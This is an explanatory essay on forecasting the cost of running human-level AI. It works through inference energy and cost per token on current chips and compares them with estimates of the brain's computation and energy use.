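# How cheap could running human-level AI become? The brain and physical limits as guides to inference cost

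## What is being forecast, and how a limit can guide the forecast

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer to a question or a page of working code. A developer trains a model once and then runs it many times, and every run takes chips, memory and electricity. Models now complete some office tasks that would take a person hours. How much of the world's work they do depends partly on what a day of that work costs and how far that cost can fall.

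Past prices are a poor guide to how far the price of running AI will fall. They have fallen fast, but the trend doesn't show where they will level off. Forecasters therefore also reason from anchors, which are quantities they know independently of the trend. One anchor is the power use of the human brain, which does human-level work on about 20 watts. Another is the least energy that physics allows for a computation. Converting either anchor into dollars takes several steps, each of which can introduce error.

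### What happens when a language model runs

A language model handles text in tokens, each of which can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character (Modular, *How does an LLM work?*). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) that a token averages about three-quarters of a word for OpenAI's models. A typed page is roughly 500 tokens.

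The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, whose values come from training. When a request arrives, the computer first passes all the request's tokens through the model together and stores the intermediate results (prefill). It then produces the output one token at a time, with another pass through the parameters for each new token (decoding). Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any given token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts one multiplication and one addition per token for each active parameter. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token, plus some more for relating each token to the text before it. This extra work becomes substantial when the text is long.

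One such addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, often used as the unit of comparison, can perform at most 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

The "16-bit" matters because a computation's precision affects how much memory, time and energy it takes. Precision is the number of binary digits, or bits, that the computer uses for each number: 16 in FP16, eight in FP8 and four in FP4. Numbers with fewer bits are coarser, but they take less memory and the computer can process them faster and with less energy. A model with a trillion parameters fills 500 gigabytes of memory in FP4 and 2,000 in FP16, and the H100 does twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in FP16. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) assumes that the energy of an operation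 grows with the square of the number of bits, so going from 16 bits to four would cut the energy by a factor of 16. A comparison of FLOP counts that ignores precision can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

Energy is measured in joules. Power is the rate of using energy, and one watt is one joule per second. Utilities bill by the kilowatt-hour, which is 3.6 million joules. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, or up to about 1,500 watts including its share of the server and data centre. Dividing a chip's FLOP/s by its watts gives FLOP per joule (FLOP/J), the usual measure of energy efficiency. For the H100 alone, this is about 1.4 trillion FLOP/J.

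### The brain in a computer's terms

A neuron, or nerve cell, signals by sending an electrical impulse, called a spike, down a fibre that branches out to other neurons. Each branch ends at a synapse, the connection to another neuron. A spike that reaches a synapse can release chemicals that affect whether the receiving neuron fires its own spike. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

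In an artificial network such as a language model, a parameter multiplies an incoming signal, and the result is added to a sum. Similarly, a synapse's strength scales the effect of an impulse, and the receiving neuron combines many such effects. On this reading, a synapse corresponds to a parameter, and a synaptic event to about one FLOP. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, an investigation for the funder then named Open Philanthropy, uses one FLOP per event for simple models and allows up to 100 for complications.

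How far to trust this comparison is an open question. Neuroscientists cannot yet reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a behaving animal, and the comparison leaves out slower chemical processes that brains also use to learn and signal. Carlsmith also doubts that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" has a clear meaning, any more than a steel bridge has an equivalent in bricks. We can still ask how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does, but published estimates differ by several orders of magnitude.

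### The cost of one workday

The quantity to forecast is the cost of one human-equivalent workday, which is the amount of AI output that matches eight hours of one person's work on tasks the AI can do. This cost breaks down as follows.

> Cost per workday = tokens per workday × FLOP per token ÷ utilisation × (hardware cost per FLOP + electricity price ÷ FLOP per joule)

- Tokens per workday is how much text the model reads and writes to get the work done.
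- FLOP per token is the arithmetic behind each token, roughly twice the number of active parameters.
- Utilisation is the share of a chip's stated maximum rate that real work achieves.
- Hardware cost per FLOP is the cost of having a chip for an hour, divided by the operations it could do in that hour at its maximum rate.
- Electricity price is what the operator pays per joule.
- FLOP per joule is how many operations the hardware gets out of that joule.

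Epoch AI's estimate for a single ChatGPT answer shows the terms at work. Five hundred tokens at 200 billion FLOP each make 10¹⁴ FLOP, which an H100 at full speed would finish in a tenth of a second. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 10%, so the answer takes a full second of chip time. At a rent of $2 an hour that second costs about a twentieth of a cent. The energy is about 1,050 joules, or 0.3 watt-hours, and at six cents per kilowatt-hour it costs less than two thousandths of a cent, some 3% of the rent. (Rents usually include power already, so a forecaster who starts from a rental price should not add the electricity again.)

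The formula separates what hardware engineers can change from what model designers can change. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) has the same split for speed: tokens per second equal the FLOP/s that the hardware achieves divided by the FLOP that the model needs per token. But the terms are not independent, and utilisation is where they get tangled. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the chip time per token, in the simplest case of a single chip and short texts, as the larger of two quantities:

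> (p × N) ÷ (b × B)  and  2N ÷ C

Here N is the number of parameters, p the number of bytes per parameter, b the number of requests the chip serves together, B the bytes per second it can fetch from memory, and C its FLOP/s. The first quantity is the time spent fetching parameters, and the second is the time spent on arithmetic. When the first is larger, the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time, and utilisation is low. If a new chip doubles C at the same price but leaves B unchanged, hardware cost per FLOP halves. But if memory bandwidth already limited the old chip, utilisation halves too, and the workday costs the same as before.

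Tokens per workday is the least certain of these numbers. The essay *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* first estimated it at about 140 million. A reader then pointed to records of real analyst work at the research firm SemiAnalysis, where eight hours' worth of work cost $7 to $30 at roughly $1 per million tokens. That one set of examples lowered the central estimate more than tenfold, to around 12 million. Most of those tokens are text that the model has already processed and stored, and reusing them takes far less computation than processing new ones. Multiplying 12 million by the full FLOP per token would therefore overstate the computation needed.

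The workday is an awkward unit in other ways. One eight-hour task takes more planning, checking and backtracking than eight one-hour tasks. A model that succeeds half the time also costs more per accepted result than per attempt. The formula gives a cost only for work that AI can do, and a low cost doesn't mean that AI can do more kinds of work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes the output that a unit of computation yields on tasks AI can already do from the share of tasks it can do at all, and objects to economic models in which enough first-year students can replace one outstanding researcher.

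### An existence proof and a bound

The brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible on 20 watts, which over eight hours is about a cent's worth of electricity. Carlsmith compares us to a builder who wants to know whether there are enough bricks for a bridge and has one old bridge to look at. Counting its bricks might show that 100,000 are enough, but not that 100,000 are necessary, because nobody has worked out how few bricks a bridge can use. The brain evolved under constraints such as the size of the genome and the impossibility of starting again from scratch, and a designer free of them might build something more efficient.

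A designer might also do worse than the brain. Although the brain runs on 20 watts, engineers may not be able to match that in silicon, or to write the software even if they have suitable hardware.

A physical limit is a bound that nothing of a given kind can pass, so its use in a forecast depends on what it covers. Ho and colleagues calculate a ceiling on FLOP per joule for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present chips, and suggest that a different way of computing might get past it. The Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit of information must release, covers any machine that erases bits. In theory, however, a machine can carry out complicated computations while erasing very few bits, so Carlsmith does not treat the limit as a firm cap on the FLOP/s needed to match a brain. Even a correct bound can be of little practical use. If no chip will come within a factor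 of a thousand of it, the forecast depends on the size of that gap.

The least energy that could do a day's human work is at most what the brain uses and at least the minimum set by whatever physical limit applies. Engineers may never match the brain, so the energy use they achieve may stay above this range. Comparing the two bounds requires an estimate of how many operations a day's work needs, because the brain's energy figure is for a whole day's work, while a physical limit is given per operation.

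### Energy, cost, price and the moving frontier

Both anchors concern energy, and energy efficiency appears only in the last term of the formula, so they are a limited guide to cost. Electricity came to about 3% of the chip rent in the ChatGPT example, and *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* assumes it is about 12% of the cost of delivering inference. At the higher figure, a chip that needed no electricity would make the workday only 12% cheaper, unless it also cost less to build or did more work per hour. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, also finds that energy costs are small compared with hardware costs. A thousandfold gain in energy efficiency therefore does not imply a thousandfold fall in cost. Energy can still matter for other reasons, such as how many chips a power supply can run.

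Cost also differs from market price. In November 2026, Anthropic cut the price of its top models from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The new models also produce tokens up to 30% faster, so part of the cut may reflect lower running costs. But *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes a price war ahead of the company's stock-market listing, and we can't tell from the prices alone how much of the cut came out of profit.

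Prices are the best guide to costs when any company can offer the same model. For two openly available Llama models, Erdil found that hosting companies charged less than twice the rent of the chips. Even then, it can be unclear how much of the price is profit and how much covers idle chips. Epoch AI calculated that a million tokens from the largest Llama model would cost 22 cents on fully used chips, against an average price of $3.50. Assuming that the hosts made no profit, it inferred that utilisation was roughly 10% or less; if they did make a profit, utilisation would be higher than this estimate. For closed models, outsiders mostly have to guess the gap between price and cost. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's gross margin is about 50%.

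Whether AI is getting cheaper or more expensive to run also depends on whether one tracks a fixed level of performance or the best models available. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of running standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models grew and used more tokens on each problem.

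Estimates conflict on whether the best models are also getting more expensive relative to the people they might replace. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, an essay of December 2025, Ord divides the cost of a task at the edge of a model's ability by the hours the task would take a person. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour by this measure, compared with $120 for a human engineer, and Ord saw moderate evidence that such hourly costs were rising. A reply, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, puts the cost of successful tasks at about 3% of human cost, with no upward trend from model to model. The estimates differ mostly because they count costs differently. Ord uses the spending cap at which a model reaches its full ability, which has to be high enough to pay for some tasks much longer than the one whose hours Ord divides by. The reply's figures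 are closer to the cost of a workday as defined here, although successful tasks may be the cheap ones. Including failures raised the figures for some models but still produced no upward trend.

The forecast is for the cost of a fixed task, a given day's work at a given standard. The first model able to do that work may cost far more to run than the forecast.

### The order of the steps

A forecaster starts by measuring today's cost, because most of the later estimates are multiples of it. The forecaster then estimates how much computation the brain performs, which gives a rough idea of the FLOP that human-level work requires. Comparing the brain's energy use with the physical minimum for the same number of operations shows how much less energy a computer could in principle use. The next steps are to estimate the limit of conventional chips and to assess the prospects of chips that work differently.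 These steps mainly concern FLOP per joule and, less directly, hardware cost per FLOP. Software affects the first terms of the formula, tokens per workday and FLOP per token, and has to be measured separately. Only then can the forecaster multiply the terms, with their uncertainties, to get a cost per workday, and divide the world's computing capacity by what one workday needs to get a number of AI workers. What governments can achieve by controlling chips depends in part on that number.

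## Measure what running a model costs today

Outsiders cannot measure the models that OpenAI or Anthropic run, but they can use an open model's published size and design to calculate what it needs on a known machine. Epoch AI did this in May 2026 for Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips connected closely enough to run one model together. Kimi K2.6 was then the most capable open model on Epoch's capabilities index. It has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active for each token.

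The rack can do 720 quadrillion FLOP/s in FP4. It has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, which it can read at 576 terabytes per second. Epoch AI assumes each request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. The averages in records of real traffic are somewhat lower, at about 6,000 and 800.

### Reading the prompt

Prefill takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, which comes to 64 billion FLOP per token and about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for the whole prompt. The rack at full speed would finish this in 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the text before it, raises the time to about 1 millisecond per request.

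The rack also has to move data. The model's weights (its parameters as stored in memory) take up 500 gigabytes in FP4, and reading them once takes 0.87 milliseconds. The rack then stores the intermediate results for each prompt, known as the KV cache. The cache is about 280 megabytes per request, so writing it takes almost no time.

Like Erdil, Epoch AI counts only the longer of the computing time and the data-movement time, because a chip can fetch the weights for the model's next layer while it computes the current one. In prefill, the chip reads the weights once for all the tokens in the batch. With 100 requests, the arithmetic takes 100 milliseconds and the data movement still takes about 1 millisecond, so the arithmetic determines the prefill time.

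### Writing the answer

Decoding needs a separate pass for each new token, so the rack reads the weights 1,000 times for a 1,000-token answer, which takes 868 milliseconds. It also rereads each request's KV cache at every step. Over the whole answer, these rereads take about 0.5 milliseconds per request, and the arithmetic takes about the same. With few requests, the arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time while the rack reads from memory.

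Batching is the remedy, since one reading of the weights can serve every request in the batch. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, describes the effect on energy with a simple formula:

> energy per token ≈ (m × b + k) ÷ b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy a step uses regardless of batch size, and m is the energy each request adds. As b grows, each token's share of k shrinks towards zero, so the energy per token approaches m.

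Operators have another trick, called chunked prefill. While decoding keeps the memory busy, the idle arithmetic units can start on the prompts of the next batch. Computing and data movement then run side by side through both stages, and a full cycle for B requests takes the larger of

> 1.5 × B milliseconds (arithmetic)  and  869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds (data movement)

Memory time and arithmetic time are equal at a batch of about 870 requests. Below that size, memory is the bottleneck and extra requests add little time. A batch of 100 takes 0.92 seconds and a batch of 869 takes 1.3 seconds, so the rack produces almost nine times the text in 1.4 times the time. Above that size, arithmetic is the bottleneck. The rack then generates 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or 667,000 a second, and more requests only make each user wait longer. (Epoch AI also gives 0.3 milliseconds for the arithmetic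 of decoding, which would put the crossover nearer 1,090 requests.) Longer prompts lower the crossover because the arithmetic of attention grows with the square of the length. At 25,000 tokens, the crossover is 130 requests.

Speculative decoding also eases the memory bottleneck. A small model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass. This roughly triples decoding speed at a given batch size and raises throughput over both stages by a factor of 1.6 to 2, but only while memory is the rack's bottleneck. With this and some finer corrections, Epoch AI's theoretical figure is a little over 600,000 output tokens per second.

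### From theory to a real rack

Real chips fall short of their specifications. To estimate by how much, Epoch AI adjusted three numbers in its model of inference to fit 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core architecture. The runs came from InferenceX, a public collection of inference experiments by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, chips achieved 65% of their stated FLOP/s and 30% of their stated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend exchanging data with one another. Requests in a batch share the fixed delay, so it raises the best batch size.

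After these corrections, the estimate for the rack is about 400,000 output tokens per second, but this is still an extrapolation. The uncorrected model overestimated the throughput measured in the experiments fivefold on average, and the fastest experiments with Kimi used systems much smaller than a full rack.

To get from tokens to joules, a forecaster needs the rack's power. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware* documentation the rack draws about 120 kilowatts. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists 1.87 kilowatts per chip with a share of the processors, networking and cooling, which makes 135 kilowatts for 72 chips. NVIDIA (2025), in its reference design for data centres, allows 1.2 megawatts for a unit of eight racks, or 150 each. The middle figure gives

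> 135,000 joules per second ÷ 400,000 tokens per second ≈ 0.34 joules per output token

The other two give 0.30 and 0.38 joules, so power is a minor source of error here, while throughput is a major one. The 0.34 joules also includes the energy used to read eight tokens of prompt for every token of answer.

Output slows sharply as prompts get longer. Epoch AI estimates that all GB200 and similar GB300 racks together would produce 20 billion output tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. The figures below assume that a single GB200 rack slows down in the same proportions.

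| Prompt and answer, in tokens | Output tokens per second | Joules per output token | Joules per token read or written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 400,000 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 120,000 | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 10,000 | 13 | 0.10 |

The energy used per output token is forty times as high with the longest prompt as with the shortest. Most of the increase comes from having more to read, since the longest prompt is sixteen times as long. The energy per token read or written rises less than threefold.

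The bottom row probably overstates the energy used by AI agents, the systems that most often work with such long texts. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but agents mostly resend text that is already in the cache. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* links to a benchmark of agent sessions in which over 95% of lookups find the text already stored. The rack doesn't have to prefill a cached prompt again, though it must still reread its cache for every token it writes.

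### How the estimate compares with measurements

InferenceX has results for this same model, rack and request length. At 50 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X* gives 13,143 tokens per second per chip, or 7.0 million tokens per second per megawatt, which is 0.14 joules per token. That count includes the prompt. Nine tokens are processed for each one written, so the energy per output token is 1.3 joules, almost four times the result from Epoch AI's model.

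SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, with results up to August 2026, reports a lower throughput for the same chip at the same speed per user. It gives 4,594 tokens per second, or 3.7 joules per output token. Different counting methods may explain some of the gap. Some set-ups run prefill and decoding on separate groups of chips, and the first comparison divides their throughput by the number of chips in one group instead of the total. SemiAnalysis warns that such results are not comparable with others, so the lower throughput is safer to use.

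Part of the gap between these readings and Epoch AI's figure comes from speed. Epoch AI requires only 35 tokens per second per user, which allows larger batches. Higher speeds raise the cost per token because each chip produces fewer tokens in total. In the first comparison, going from 50 to 99 tokens per second per user cuts a chip's output to less than an eighth.

*token economics* (2026) uses a different line of reasoning and reaches an estimate between the two. Each decoding step should last about as long as a rack needs to read its whole memory once, because a longer step would only give it time to reread the same data for no benefit. For recent Nvidia chips this is about 20 milliseconds. With roughly 2,000 requests in each step, the rack generates about 128,000 tokens per second, which at 135 kilowatts is about one joule per token. This estimate leaves out the work of processing prompts.

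The most thorough public measurements come from the ML.Energy project at the University of Michigan. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 46 models in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 chips (the B200 is the chip in the GB200 rack). One of the models, a version of the Chinese model Qwen 3, is similar in design to Kimi and has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. At its most efficient, it used about 0.4 joules per output token on difficult science questions. That figure counts only the chips. Chips take 50–70% of a data centre's power, according to earlier studies the paper cites, so the full figure is nearer 0.6 to 0.8 joules.

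In the same measurements, energy use depended heavily on the task. A smaller Qwen model with 32 billion parameters used 0.15 joules per token in ordinary conversation and 0.31 when it reasoned through science problems. Longer answers need more cache, so only 128 requests fitted in memory at once, compared with 512 in conversation. The reasoning answers were also eleven times longer, so a reasoning answer took 2,192 joules and a conversational one took 95.

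Operators report energy per prompt. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours (about 1,200 joules), and that Google put its median Gemini text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours (about 900 joules). Google's figure is for May 2025, according to *Every AI Answer Has a Physical Cost. How Large Is It Really?* (Laurent, 2026). Neither figure can be converted to energy per token without knowing the length of the answers.

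*Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study by Microsoft researchers in the journal *Joule*, estimates a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for large models in well-run data centres, with the middle half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. A summary, *Energy use of AI inference*, also gives the typical answer length, 300 tokens, which makes 3.7 joules per token. With answers of 5,000 tokens, the median was 3.91 watt-hours, or 2.8 joules per token. These figures are high compared with the Qwen results, but the models studied include Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, more than twelve times as many as Kimi uses.

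A reasonable starting value for a model like Kimi K2.6 on 2026 hardware, with 8,000-token prompts, is therefore 1 to 4 joules per output token. Epoch AI's figure of 0.34 joules is better read as what a full and well-tuned rack might achieve. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) uses a similar working value for current models in general, 1.8 joules, within a range of 0.4 to 7.

### Hardware and electricity

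In 2023 electricity was a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues considered an H100 chip that sold for $30,000, drew 700 watts and lasted five years. Running it continuously for those five years uses about 31,000 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $3,000, a tenth of the price of the chip.

Electricity's share of the cost has hardly changed since 2023. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 chip costs $1.86 an hour for a large cloud company that owns it and $4.00 for a customer who rents it. These rates include power, the rest of the server, data centre space and the cost of capital. Litowitz and colleagues give an electricity price of 7 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for American industry. At 1.87 kilowatts, the electricity therefore costs 13 to 15 cents an hour, which is 7–8% of the owner's cost and under 4% of the rent. At the 10 cents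 per kilowatt-hour used in the 2023 example, it would be a tenth of the owner's cost, as it was then. A more efficient chip might save somewhat more than its electricity bill, because part of the payment for space covers supplying power and removing heat.

A full rack costs its owner about $134 an hour. At 400,000 tokens per second, that comes to 9 cents per million output tokens, of which electricity is less than one cent. At the throughput SemiAnalysis measured in August, the cost is about $1 per million. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, Epoch AI's model implies about $3.70.

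Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, charges $4 per million output tokens and also charges for the prompt. Epoch AI guesses that this price is close to Moonshot's cost. If so, the cost is far above 9 cents. Renting chips at $4.00 an hour with the August throughput would bring it to about $2.20, or $4.40 if the chips sat idle half the time. But the guess may be wrong, and Moonshot may be making a good profit. Either way, the cost of a token depends at least as much on how fully the operator uses its chips as on what the chips can do.

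### Common errors

Many estimates go wrong by starting from a chip's maximum speed. NVIDIA advertises 1,440 quadrillion FLOP/s in FP4 for the rack, twice the figure that Epoch AI used, but the higher number applies only to calculations in which half the values are zeros that the chip can skip. Real workloads fall far short of even the lower figure. A GB200 chip's stated 10 quadrillion FLOP/s at 1,200 watts works out to 8.3 trillion FLOP per joule. At 13,143 tokens per second and 64 billion FLOP per token, not counting attention, the chip does only 0.84 quadrillion FLOP/s, a utilisation of 8%. Including power for the server and cooling, that is 0.45 trillion FLOP per joule, eighteen times less than the figure based on the chip's specifications. Forecasters who compare physical limits with today's chips need to say whether they are using the peak or the achieved efficiency.

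Energy use doesn't closely follow the FLOP count either. In *TokenPowerBench* (2025), the largest Llama 3 model tested on H100 chips had 70 times the parameters of the smallest but used only 7.3 times the energy per token. Chung and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 32 billion active parameters used 3.6 times as much energy as one with 3 billion, although it does about ten times the arithmetic. They also found that changing from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers saved a median of 11% of the energy with batches of 65 to 256 requests, but always used more energy with batches of 8 to 16, because converting the numbers takes extra computation. The newer B200 chip used a median of 35% less energy than the H100 when both had to meet the same speed, but the results ranged from 82% less to 53% more.

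Ignoring batching makes AI look far more expensive to run than it is. Hugging Face's AI Energy Score tests models with one request at a time, and Chung and colleagues object that this leaves the chip mostly idle. In their own tests, larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. In the extreme case, where a whole GB200 rack serves a single user, the fixed delay of 5 milliseconds alone would limit it to 200 tokens per second. If the rack still drew full power, each token would take about 670 joules.

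Leaving out cooling and idle time has the opposite effect. For the GB200, counting the full 1.87 kilowatts instead of the chip's rated power adds 56%. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates the energy use of closed models, assumes that an average American data centre uses 1.45 times as much energy as its computers, and it adds the energy of idle capacity. Idle time affects cost even more than energy. A rack that works half the time costs its owner nearly as much per hour as one that never stops, so each token costs almost twice as much. However, chips that are waiting for memory draw less than their rated power, so dividing the power set aside for a rack by its output, as the 0.34-joule estimate above does, can overstate the electricity used.

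Finally, input and output tokens differ in cost, so the price per token depends on which are counted. The August result from SemiAnalysis works out to 11 cents per million tokens if the prompt is included and about a dollar if only the answer is counted. Counting only the answer can also mislead, because a short answer spreads the energy used to read the prompt over few tokens. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a small Llama model on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, with 16 requests at a time and prompts of about 4,000 tokens. When the answers grew from 10 tokens to 512, the energy per output token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72, while the total for all 16 requests rose from 1,190 joules to 5,930. If energy rises linearly between these two points, each output token added about 0.6 joules,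 and each prompt token took less than 0.02.

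## Estimate how much computation the brain performs

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s a computer would need, given the right software, to do any mental task that a brain can do. He also put the question to more than 30 experts.

| Method | What it measures | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | Signals between neurons, and the FLOP needed to model each one | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
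| Function | Software that does the job of one part of the brain, scaled up to the whole | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Energy | The most computation that 20 watts could pay for | no more than 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | The brain's internal data traffic, compared with a computer's | 10¹⁴ or less, up to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

All four figures assume a computer with enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy. Real machines fall well short of that, as the GB200 rack's 8% utilisation shows, so a machine that matched the brain would need a higher rated speed than these figures.

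### Modelling the brain's mechanisms

The simplest estimate multiplies three numbers:

> FLOP/s = number of synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per synaptic event

The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.

Lennie estimated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex fire an average of 0.16 times per second, and calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. This rules out the average of 100 used in several older estimates, although some neurons can fire faster than that. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

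The third input is 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event. At the low end, a computer models a spike's effect on the receiving neuron's voltage with one addition. Eight-bit numbers are probably precise enough, because most studies find that a synapse's strength carries only a few bits of information. The high end covers a published estimate of 40 FLOP for modeling how a synapse's effect builds and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for anything else the simple model misses.

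The lowest inputs give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the highest give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷. Values from the middle of each range give

> 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP ≈ 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

which happens to be the maximum 16-bit speed of a single H100.

The FLOP per synaptic event affects the estimate most, because it varies by a factor of 100 while the other two inputs vary by a factor of 10 each. The choice of when to update synapses matters even more. The formula counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, but many brain simulations update every synapse at fixed intervals. With intervals of one millisecond, a synapse that receives one spike a second needs 1,000 updates instead of one. Even at one FLOP per update, the total is then 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith regards the wasted updates to silent synapses as an engineering problem rather than something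 the brain's abilities depend on.

A working model would also have to calculate when each neuron fires. This could add a lot of computation, even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least 1,000 to one, because a model may have to check every neuron at every time step. The amount of computation depends on the neuron model. A very simple function, calculated 100 times a second for each of 10¹¹ neurons, takes 10¹³ FLOP/s. The Izhikevich model, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith's best guess is that the Hodgkin-Huxley model includes more detail than the brain's abilities require.

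The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows what rule the brain uses to change its synapses. In artificial networks, the standard learning method roughly doubles the computation of running the network. Several of the experts were comfortable with 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, which stays within the range above. The brain also signals in other ways, such as through chemicals that drift between cells and through glia, the brain cells that are not neurons. Most of these signals are slower than spikes or less precisely aimed, and Carlsmith guesses that they add little computation.

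### How much a single neuron might compute

Neurons may not be the simple devices that these estimates are based on. A neuron receives most of its inputs on branches called dendrites, which can produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies did.

In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure this complexity by training artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Simulating 10¹¹ neurons this way would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of the mechanistic range. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor. When they removed its effects from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

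Carlsmith finds the result suggestive but gives it little weight. A more thorough search might find a smaller network, as Beniaguev and colleagues expected, and the brain may not depend on the exact timing they tried to predict. The computation needed to predict something also differs from the computation it performs. For example, a hurricane cannot do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing the neuron more directly by teaching a real one a task that a network of this size can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned it, that would be strong evidence against simple neuron models.

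The tree structure of dendrites may also limit how much computation they add, because each branch receives only its own share of the inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP each, and then applies a non-linear function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, and each branch applies its own function before passing the result on, the total rises only to 1,120. However, this comparison assumes that the model processes all the inputs at every step even without dendrites. If it would otherwise compute only when spikes arrived, but dendrites required it to recalculate a hundred branches every millisecond, they could multiply the total by a hundred.

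### Scaling up from a part of the brain

The functional method avoids questions about neurons by starting from a job that software can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it in 1988 to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In Moravec's experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye needs about ten such detections per fibre each second, so

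> 1,000,000 fibres × 10 detections per second × 100 calculations = 10⁹ calculations per second

The forecaster then scales up from the retina to the brain. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, up to 100,000 times the mass, and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on which of these the forecaster uses, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Moravec scaled by mass and volume and estimated 10¹⁴.

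The retina does more than find edges and movement. For example, it anticipates where a moving object will be and adapts to changes in light. More recently, researchers have trained artificial networks to predict how retinal cells spike in response to natural images. Carlsmith estimates that two such networks would need 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to model a whole retina. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

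These results are at least 10,000 times Moravec's, partly because the later networks have to reproduce the spikes of individual cells, whereas Moravec estimated the computation needed to do the retina's job. The networks may also be larger than they need to be. One uses about as much computation on a 50-by-50-pixel black-and-white image as a good image classifier uses on a 224-by-224-pixel colour image.

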